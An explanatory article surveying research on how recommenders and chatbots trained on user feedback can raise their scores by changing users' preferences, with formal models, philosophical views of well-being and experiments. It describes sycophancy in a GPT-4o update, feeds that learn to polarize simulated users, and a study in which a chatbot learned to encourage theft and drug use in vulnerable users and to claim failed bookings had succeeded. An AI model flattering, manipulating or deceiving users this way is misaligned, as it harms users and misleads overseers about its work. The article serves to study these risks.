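# How AI systems change the enjoyment, wants and judgments they are trained to satisfy

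## The human signals AI systems optimize and the ways they can move

Many AI systems learn from the people who use them. Recommenders, which choose the items each user sees, learn from what people watch, skip and rate. Chatbots learn partly from which answers people approve of. Engineers pick a measured response of this kind, called a signal, and train the system to raise it, assuming that a higher signal means the person is better served. That is often true, but the system can also raise the signal by changing the person, and engineers can't tell from the signal alone which has happened.

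Suppose a video feed occasionally asks viewers to rate a video from 1 to 5, and the average rating rises from 3.2 in January to 3.5 in December. The videos may have improved, or a year on the feed may have changed the viewers so that they enjoy clips that would have bored them in January.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a feed. The company picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how well the video matches their interests. A small model trained on the answers predicts how likely a viewer is to be satisfied with a video, and the feed promotes or demotes videos accordingly. Meta ran an A/B test with more than 10 million users, giving a random group the new version while a comparison group kept the old one. High ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent. Some of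 this improvement surely comes from better matching. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb marked a video as a true interest, viewers agreed 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for the new model.

### Three signals

Reported enjoyment is how much people say they like something. YouTube asks viewers to give videos one to five stars and counts only the time they spend on four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in the survey, so a model predicts how they would have answered, and the company holds back some real answers to check the predictions. The equivalent in a chatbot is the thumbs-up button.

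A feed tuned to one survey question will differ somewhat from a feed tuned to another, because viewers' answers to the two questions only partly agree. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three surveys that Meta ran on a video feed in 18 countries around the end of 2024. The surveys asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. Answers about coming back correlated at 0.63 with answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with answers about interests. These correlations are solid, but they leave well over half of the variation in one answer unexplained by the other.

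Observed choices are things people do, such as clicking, watching and returning. Companies usually call this behavior engagement when they use it as a stand-in for value to the user. YouTube's early recommender relied on clicks until the company learned in 2011 that a click does not mean the person watched the video. In its hypothetical example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on several videos but finds only someone in a bedroom talking about the match. YouTube added viewing time in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20 percent. Chatbot companies track behavior too. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful.

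Considered judgment is what a person thinks good or right after reflection. The YouTube engineer who wrote the company's account admits staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. That night was a success when measured by viewing time, but no button records what a viewer thinks of such a night the next morning. The survey question that comes closest is "Was this video worth your time?", but viewers answer it straight after the video, which leaves little time for reflection.

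Chatbot developers have begun to write users' considered judgment into their models' instructions instead. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, accepts only forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their own skills may not endorse the same reliance. Because the standard is hypothetical, the model has to infer what the person would endorse, which can introduce errors that counting clicks does not.

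### From a signal to a trained system

To train on a signal, engineers turn it into a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. The thing they train is a policy: the rule by which the system picks its next action from what it has observed. For a feed, the policy takes the record of everything the viewer has seen and chosen so far and returns the next list of videos. In reinforcement learning the system tries actions, receives scores, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Formally, training looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

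$$R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_{H-1}$$

as large as possible, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the horizon, the number of future steps that count.

A system with a horizon of one step is myopic. A myopic feed never has a reason to show a clip that will earn a rating of 2 if it has one that will earn a 5. With a horizon of 100 steps, showing the 2 can produce a higher total. The feed loses three points now, but it gains almost five if the clip raises each of the next 99 ratings by a twentieth of a point. The total is the same whether the clip raises those ratings by teaching the viewer something or by nudging the viewer's taste toward material that the feed has in bulk. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, noted that recommenders had traditionally been myopic and that companies were increasingly training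 them for long-term engagement. They added that even myopic systems can influence users in undesirable ways.

Chatbots are trained through a similar process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. People cannot rate millions of responses by hand, so reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts by training a second model, the reward model, on a limited set of human ratings or comparisons, and then trains the chatbot against that model's predictions. YouTube and Meta similarly predict survey answers for people who never gave any. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard version of this method represents what people want with a single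 fixed reward function, even though what people want changes.

OpenAI wrote its post after one such training run went wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, using among other things a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was sycophantic. It agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of good advice, validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. Users had liked the model in A/B tests, but a few expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

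### Four ways a score can rise

Suppose the feed whose average rating rose from 3.2 to 3.5 has 100 viewers. In January, 60 of them rate its videos 4 and the other 40 rate them 2, which gives the average of 3.2.

The feed may serve viewers better by showing 15 of the 40 dissatisfied viewers videos that they would have rated 4 all along. This brings the average rating to 3.5.

Or the people may change. The feed keeps showing the same kind of video, and 15 of the 40 come to like it. The average is again 3.5.

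The report can also change while the person stays the same. If the company rewords its question or asks it at a more cheerful moment, 30 viewers may answer one point higher about videos they like as much as before. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence that this happens easily. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical, and their stated preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

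Finally, the population may change. If 20 of the dissatisfied viewers stop using the feed, the average rises to 3.5, although none of the 80 who remain is happier.

A comparison group can rule out a reworded question as the explanation, provided both groups get the new wording. The departure of dissatisfied users is harder to rule out. Bakhshi and colleagues correct for people who ignore surveys by estimating how likely each kind of user is to respond, based on age, region, activity and time on the platform, and then weighting the answers they received. This helps account for users who don't respond, but it can't recover the opinions of people who have deleted the app. Retention figures help with that group. Meta reports that retention rose along with its ratings, so a mass exit of dissatisfied users is unlikely to explain that gain.

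It is much harder to separate better service from a change in the person, because the system causes both and a comparison group reveals only their combined effect. The experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted 14 days, long enough to show that a new ranking works but too short to show how a year of it would change anyone's taste. The company also cannot directly observe its viewers' preferences, meaning how they rank or value the options at a given time. Analysts infer them from choices and reports, the same signals that the system is raising. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2022 that the standard engagement measures assign no value, good or bad, to a change in preferences. A system could completely change a user's preferences and still count as performing well, so long as the user stayed engaged.

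Flattery can work by more than one route at once. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up because they enjoyed the compliment, even though their standards haven't changed. In that case, only the report has risen. If months of agreement make the user more confident in a bad plan, the person has changed too.

The clearest example of a system changing a person comes from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues. Alice has health problems, and she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns to soothe her worries about her health because this produced more satisfaction during training than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and she is content, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Her contentment is real, so a better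 survey would not expose a problem. This is an induced preference shift, a change in preferences that would not have happened, or not in that form, without the system. Whether the earlier or the later Alice should judge the assistant is a separate dispute.

### Why the route matters for well-being

Whether it is enough that Alice is satisfied depends on what makes a life go well. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts the answers into three groups. Hedonists hold that the best life is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or the awareness of beauty, are good for people whether or not they want them.

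Parfit tested desire theories with a case that also fits engagement. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another injection. The injections bring neither pleasure nor pain, and you will always have enough of them. If a life goes better the more desire-fulfilment it contains in total, then the person who made you an addict has done you a favor, because you now fulfil a very strong desire every day. Parfit found this implausible. He preferred a version of the theory that counts only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, since the addict never wanted to become one and always regrets it. This version handles the drug case but helps less with Alice, who regrets nothing because her preference about her life as a whole has changed along with her appetite.

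At the end of the same text, Parfit sketched what philosophers now call a hybrid theory. Perhaps neither pleasure nor knowledge is worth much alone, and what is good for people is to have good things while strongly wanting them. According to Woodard's *Hybrid Theories*, later versions share the claim that something is part of a person's well-being if, only if and because it is objectively good and the person engages with it in the right way. They differ over what counts as the right way. Shelly Kagan and Robert Adams require the person to enjoy the good thing, while Joseph Raz and Richard Kraut require the person to want or pursue it. Other versions could require endorsement. To show why getting what you want is not enough, Kraut describes a man who spends his winters knocking down icicles with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks. The man gets just what he wants, but on Kraut's view it does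 him no good.

Reported enjoyment, observed choice and considered judgment correspond closely to enjoyment, wanting and endorsement, so all these signals measure the subjective half of what a hybrid theory requires. A system can supply both halves by improving its videos, but if it raises its score by changing the viewer, it can produce only the subjective half. On a strict hybrid theory, the viewer then gains nothing, however high the ratings. YouTube has run into this problem in practice. It acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it does not want to recommend them. It relies on human evaluators to judge quality because satisfaction scores cannot measure it.

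Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, makes the requirement stricter by holding that the enjoyment must be of the good thing itself. Someone who reads poetry but enjoys only the chocolate they are eating is not enjoying poetry, even though the pleasure and the worthwhile activity happen together. Similarly, a student who learns algebra from a chatbot but enjoys only its praise is not enjoying algebra, though the session will earn a high rating. Hurka also argues that what matters about the attitude is that it fits its object, and that this fit is objective. If he is right, the label "hybrid" is misleading, and enjoyment manufactured for something worthless does not provide even half of what a good life needs.

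Brad Hooker, as Woodard reports, objects to the strict view with the example of a man who starts having a drink he can savor each night before bed. The man's life surely gets a little better, even though no worthwhile goal is involved. Moderate hybrid theories allow for this by giving enjoyment some value alone and more when the thing enjoyed is good. On a moderate theory, a feed that taught its viewers to love trivial clips would do them some good, though less than the scores suggest, and they would lose whatever better things the clips displaced. A thoroughgoing hedonist would see a loss only if total pleasure fell. The worry about changed people therefore rests partly on a contested view of well-being, though Parfit's example of the addict shows that it can also arise for people who believe in no objective goods.

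None of this makes influence wrong in itself. People change all the time, and Kanwal and Tran list some of the causes: growing older, being hungry, living through scarcity, and even choosing, since people often value a thing more after they pick it. Parents and schools try to shape what children care about, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. The hybrid theories give a reason to welcome some changes, because a person who takes no pleasure in the good things within reach is better off learning to enjoy them. The YouTube engineer's son came to understand linear algebra through recommended videos. YouTube recommended the creator Tyler Oakley to the engineer's daughter because other viewers with her tastes watched him, and she became such a fan that the family took her to meet him. That was very likely an induced preference shift, and it doesn't seem to have harmed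 anyone.

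## Why changing the user can pay

The engineer's daughter probably became a more valuable viewer once she was a fan of Tyler Oakley, since fans come back for new videos. A system trained on return visits would get more reward from her after the change, whether or not anyone at YouTube had planned it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this situation that lets us calculate when changing a person increases a system's reward and how the answer depends on the system's time horizon.

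### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a sequence of decisions with a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system observes the state of the world and picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. The dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

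- $S$ is the set of possible states of the outside world, such as the list of videos already shown.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each next pair of world and mind, given the current pair and the action. One action can therefore change both the video on the screen and the viewer's taste.
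- $R_\theta$ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function, so a given event always gets the same score. In a DR-MDP, the same clip can score 2 under one cognitive state and 4 under another, so someone has to decide which score to use.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would extract from their feedback at that moment. The definition is practical but messy, because current techniques mix up taste with mood, hunger and mistaken belief. Someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten would seem to have a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues think such cases generally shouldn't count as changes in reward, but they doubt that engineers can fully separate them from changes in preference. So when viewers give higher ratings because they were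 in a good mood when surveyed, the model may treat this as a change in their reward function.

### What counts as influence

To say that a system changed someone, one needs a comparison. The model assumes an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the course of the person's cognitive states over $H$ steps. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

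$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

that is, if it makes some course of change more or less likely than it would have been with an idle system. Preventing a change counts as well. A feed that keeps a teenager on cartoons they would otherwise have outgrown has influenced them, and so has a tutor who gets them interested in algebra.

An influence incentive exists when every policy with the highest expected score influences the person. If one top-scoring policy leaves the person on their natural course, there is no incentive in this sense. Training might still produce another top-scoring policy that changes them.

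Inaction is easy to picture for an assistant that can stay silent, but harder for a feed, which has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. With a different default, the same feed could count as influencing people more, less or not at all.

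### Bob and the conspiracy content

Their main example concerns a man called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. At the next step, Bob holds a conspiracy theorist's view if the system showed him the content, and his original view if it did nothing. The two views score the system's actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
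|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's changed view | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the person's view at each step scores that step, and write $R_{\theta_t}$ for the score at step $t$. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total the real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = R_{\theta_0} + R_{\theta_1} + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}$$

They compare it with seven other objectives, which bear on whose judgment should count. The real-time version matters here because recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement come close to it. Each click comes from the user as they are when they click, and training adds up the clicks.

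The system loses 100 points for the first piece of conspiracy content, since Bob still holds his original view when he sees it. It gains 100 points for each later piece because his view has changed by then.

| Horizon | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the system does best to leave Bob alone. With a horizon of three or more, it does best to convert him immediately and keep him converted. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$ and influence earns $100H - 200$, so influence earns more when $H$ is above about 2.2.

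Making Bob's original dislike stronger only lengthens the horizon needed for influence to raise the total score. If the first piece of content lost 1,000 points instead of 100, influence would start to raise the total at a horizon of 13. This is because the original Bob objects only once, and the changed Bob approves at every later step.

One could argue that the original Bob should object more strongly when the horizon is longer, since more of his future is at stake. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If he may raise his objection to outweigh the later approval, the changed Bob may raise his approval in response, and the numbers escalate without limit.

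A bolder reply is that the calculation is right and the system should convert Bob, because the converted Bob really gains 100 points at every step. That requires assuming that well-being can be added up over time and that a point for the converted Bob is worth the same as a point for the unconverted Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

The second assumption leads to an odd result in another of the paper's examples. A person's original self gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Their changed self gives 25 points for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over five steps, a system that leaves the person alone earns 25 points. A system that influences the person for four steps and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25, or 85. The second system earns more despite going against the wishes of both selves,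 because the changed self gives higher ratings to both options. A feed trained on a five-point survey could likewise raise its scores by making its viewers less demanding, even if they never wanted that.

An influence incentive need not be bad, however. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired but is glad of it once energized. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, even though the numbers are the same as in Bob's case.

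### When a long horizon guarantees the incentive

Bob's numbers are invented, but the paper's Theorem 1 shows that the same thing happens across a class of models. Each model is finite and has exactly two reward functions, one for the original person and one for the changed person. Its transitions are deterministic, meaning an action always has the same result in the same situation. The person changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach, and then can't change back.

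Write $\theta_0$ for the original cognitive state and $\theta_1$ for the changed one. The theorem uses the long-run average score per step,

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{RT}(\text{first } h \text{ steps of } \pi \text{ from } s, \theta).$$

Let $s'$ be the state just after the influence action, $s_0$ the starting state, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that some policy $\pi$ satisfies

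$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon$$

for a positive number $\varepsilon$. Then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the system can earn a higher average from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one, then with enough steps every top-scoring policy changes the person.

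The proof works because a steady gain outweighs a one-time loss if the process runs long enough. The system needs a fixed number of steps to reach the point where it can influence the person, and it may lose points on the way. After that, it scores on average more than $\varepsilon$ higher per step than any policy that leaves the person alone.

The theorem doesn't quite apply to Bob's case, because a single idle step restores his original view. It would apply if his conversion were permanent, since the long-run averages would then be 100 and 10.

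A "sufficiently long" horizon could be far longer than any real system uses. If a system loses 1,000 points by changing someone and then gains a hundredth of a point per step, it needs more than 100,000 steps to gain more than it lost. Real people also have more than two possible states of mind, change unpredictably, and often drift back. The theorem describes the best policy in a fully known model, so it doesn't show that a real training run would find that policy, or that any existing feed meets the condition. Still, the condition is mild, requiring only a lasting change that makes someone slightly more rewarding to serve. Learning to enjoy good films could meet it, without any deception or a vulnerable user.

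### What a longer horizon changes

Before 2024, researchers gave conflicting advice about how far ahead systems should plan. Some recommended keeping systems myopic, so that future changes in the user would not increase their reward. Others had found that one-step systems can have incentives to influence the user, or argued that a longer horizon could remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by pointing out that a longer horizon has several effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost at first, and includes later losses in the total reward.

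In one constructed example, the system commits at the start either to leaving a person alone or to carrying out an influence plan. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. The plan loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the next step, 8 on the one after, then 7, and so on.

| Horizon | Total for leaving the person alone | Total for the influence plan |
|---|---|---|
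| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person, because the change takes two steps. With a horizon of 2 to 5 steps, it can change them but would score lower by doing so. From 6 to 15 steps, changing them raises its total score. At 16 steps or more it never does, because the total includes later steps on which changing them gains few points or loses some.

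Each real kind of influence presumably has its own threshold. Teaching someone a difficult idea or slowly building a habit takes many steps, and a system trained with a shorter horizon never gets to try either. Shortening the horizon therefore rules out slow influence, whether helpful or harmful, but doesn't prevent fast influence.

### Why one-step systems also change people

Clickbait is the paper's example of fast influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but later reduces the reader's trust. Suppose the system earns 5 points for showing a trusting reader a news story and 8 for showing them clickbait. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and the system then earns 1 point for news and 0 for clickbait. One news story restores the reader's trust.

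A system that considers only the next step shows clickbait to the trusting reader, because it earns 8 points instead of 5, and news to the disillusioned reader, because it earns 1 point instead of 0. Over ten steps, it alternates between clickbait and news and collects 45 points, whereas showing news every time would have earned 50. The one-step objective rewards the system for repeatedly disillusioning the reader, even though this lowers its total.

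Looking two steps ahead solves the problem if the system makes a new plan at every step. News followed by clickbait would earn 13 points and the reverse order would earn 9, so the system shows news. The same comparison favors news at the next step, so the system never shows the clickbait it planned. If training instead uses episodes with a fixed end, the best policy is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because there are no later steps where lost trust could reduce the points earned.

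According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that this can replace one problem with another. In their hypothetical recommender, clickbait stops being worthwhile for the system as the horizon grows, but encouraging addiction, which takes many steps, becomes worthwhile.

Engineers may also be mistaken about which systems are myopic. YouTube's recommender in 2016 was myopic in form, but its objective was watch time over the whole session, which depends on what the viewer and the system do after the current video. Suppose the company records these sessions, retrains its predictions on them, deploys the new version and repeats. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop amounts to policy improvement, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough and the environment stays stable, the loop reaches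 the same policy as long-horizon training would. The effective horizon is then the longest period the metric covers. In practice, predictions are imperfect, audiences change, and companies filter and reorder the results. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much these factors weaken the effect.

Chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, and this training also has a horizon of one if each reply counts as a step. The model can still flatter a user within a single reply, by inferring their opinions from how they phrase a question and fitting its answer to them. It doesn't need a plan for the rest of the conversation.

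### User tampering

A recommender can benefit from changing a user's mind without having an explicit model of it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first posted in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans show why with the example of two students who have just joined a media platform. Both click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The platform's records for the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The students' later clicks therefore depend on interests that the system never observes directly and that its recommendations may change.

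To trace how this could pay, they draw a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark decisions, facts about the world, and rewards. Let $A_t$ be the recommendation at step $t$, $S_t$ the recorded behavior, $R_t$ the reward, and $\theta^T_t$ the user's hidden interests. One path in the diagram is

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t.$$

The system recommends something and the user clicks on it, which is what the designers want. Another path is

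$$A_t \to \theta^T_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}.$$

Here the recommendation changes the user's interests, and the changed interests produce later clicks. When a variable lies on a path from a system's decision to its reward, researchers say the system has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. If the system can also raise its expected reward by moving the variable in some direction, it has an instrumental goal to move it that way.

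Kasirzadeh and Evans then define user tampering as learnable for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step. A recommender exploits user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same learning process would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. For example, a feed might show someone articles they rarely click on because these articles will make them click more on something else next week. A feed trained without this effect on preferences wouldn't do this, because showing those articles wouldn't lead to more clicks later.

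The DR-MDP makes a different comparison, between the system and an idle one. The one-step clickbait feed influences its readers, because they would have stayed trusting if it had shown only news. But it would also show clickbait to trusting readers in the imaginary world, because the click alone is worth 8 points. It therefore changes its readers without exploiting user tampering.

The definition is clear in theory but hard to apply to a live platform. Researchers can build the imaginary world only in a simulation. Two training runs of the same recommender may also behave differently in some state by chance, so a single difference would be weak evidence of tampering.

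A forum post, *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, treats shifting human preferences as a special case of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree in the case of recommenders, because the system changes the user, who is part of the environment, and not the rule that a click earns a point. The distinction matters in practice because several proposed remedies for reward tampering work only if the system's observations don't depend on the person's true preferences, and a recommender that met this condition would have nothing to learn from.

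Reward tampering is a better description when a system learns its reward function from people while pursuing it. Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020) showed that such a system may deliberately push the learning process in one direction or avoid learning. It may even choose an action worse than some alternative under every relevant reward function, as happened with the generous rater.

### Incentive, strategy and intent

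An influence incentive depends on the objective and on how people respond to the system, so we can work it out before training, as in Bob's case. Whether training then produces the rewarded strategy depends on factors such as whether the system ever tries the necessary steps and whether its learning method can connect a click in March to a recommendation in January. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for exploitation. Some training runs in simulated settings have produced such strategies. An imperfectly trained system may also change people by accident, even when influence doesn't increase its reward.

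The two papers also differ over side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for acting randomly. Its random recommendations may well change people's tastes, compared with no recommendations. They count this as an influence incentive, because any system that succeeds at the objective will also change people. Under the causal definition there is no incentive, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. Earlier researchers preferred this narrower definition because they assumed that accidental changes tend to be less harmful than changes that increase the reward. Results from simulated recommenders gave Carroll and colleagues reason to doubt this, so they chose the broader definition as the more cautious one.

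Intent, in the ordinary sense, would also require the system to represent the change in the person and act in order to bring it about. A policy that scores higher by influencing people may be just a long table of which item to show after which clicks, in which training has kept the entries that scored well. Such a table could convert Bob as effectively as a system that planned to. Since both could make the same choices and get the same scores, researchers would have to examine how each system arrives at its choices to tell them apart.

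## Experiments in which training discovers influence over users

Even when influencing users would raise a system's score, training may not discover how to do it. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether it does by training systems in settings where influence raises the score and recording what the systems learn. Most of these experiments use simulated people, because deliberately exploiting real ones would be costly and unethical. More recently, companies have also published results from systems trained on live users.

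### Unit tests for a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that are supposed to improve only their present score. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would raise the score over time but the learner doesn't learn to act on it, however long it trains. To find out when incentives stay hidden, they wrote two unit tests (small checks of a single behavior), neither of which includes a person.

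In the supervised-learning test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. This guess adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces error later. A program that makes it has learned to make its own task easier, as a feed might by making its viewers more predictable.

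The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the reward at the next step. A program with a horizon of one step should therefore always defect, even though always cooperating would earn more on average. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

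Ordinary training methods passed both tests almost every time. Failures became common when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method for tuning a learner's settings. It trains many copies of the learner at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The scoring rule stayed the same, but copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the method compared them, so it duplicated them. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain such a copy, and shorter intervals led to more failures because they allowed more rounds of selection.

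Some populations failed even with an interval of one step, when the method's horizon was no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues suspected that this was because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, and is receiving the reward for that. They tested this using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, with a one-step horizon and no population. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, its estimates were based mostly on the rewards of 0 for cooperating twice and −0.5 for defecting twice, which favored cooperation. It rarely received the 0.5 for switching to defection.

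These results weaken the case for keeping systems myopic. A system trained with a one-step horizon can still learn to give up reward now for more later. Moving learners between copies of the environment prevented most failures in the unit tests, but it didn't work well in the same researchers' toy news recommender.

In that recommender, seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user typically remained. Accuracy rose partly because users' interests changed and partly because the mix of users did. Any recommender would cause some change in this simulation, since Krueger and colleagues wrote the effect into it. They found that the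 training method made the change larger, but only among recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time.

### A feed that polarizes its users first

In a simulation first posted in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans explicitly gave the system a long horizon. A feed recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. The "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan.

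If the strong-left user never changed, 30 left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the limit, showing those first and then 20 left-wing articles would earn about 16 clicks.

Q-learning found a plan of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which allowed it to tell the types of user apart. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for a quarter of the session and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to centrist users, whom it had no useful way to polarize. The three phases also appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

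Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude one that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The crude policy earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because the learner kept settling on polarization when a much less manipulative policy was about as good. The comparison is a little unclear, though, because about three of the ten random articles will come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarizes people somewhat by accident.

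The researchers also chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, so that they wouldn't miss a tampering policy if it scored highest. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the incentive to tamper exists, but it doesn't reliably show whether the neural networks behind a commercial feed would find the same policy.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

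A chatbot can affect people in far more ways than a feed with three sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win its users' approval. The model already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by a second language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both sets and began the next round with the updated version.

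The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in 28 sub-environments, which covered four kinds of use:

- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft, and approve when the chatbot encourages it.
- **Booking help.** Users ask for a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails. They can't see the failure, and they tend to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentions it.
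- **Advice on actions.** Users are unsure whether to do something risky, such as take up smoking. If they do it, the simulation gives them a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Political questions.** Users give away their opinion in how they phrase a question, and they approve of agreement.

At the start, the model behaved well apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging theft and drug use, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, and leaving out the risks of actions they were considering. It also came to agree with even the most extreme political views. In a version of the therapy conversations where half the users rewarded encouragement, the share of harmful replies to those users on the most dangerous topics rose from almost zero to 100 percent. Google's Gemma-2 models,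 including one more than three times as large, learned similar behavior.

Williams and colleagues knew that most people in therapy would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so they repeated the experiment with a mix of exploitable and non-exploitable users. They gave the model notes that described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

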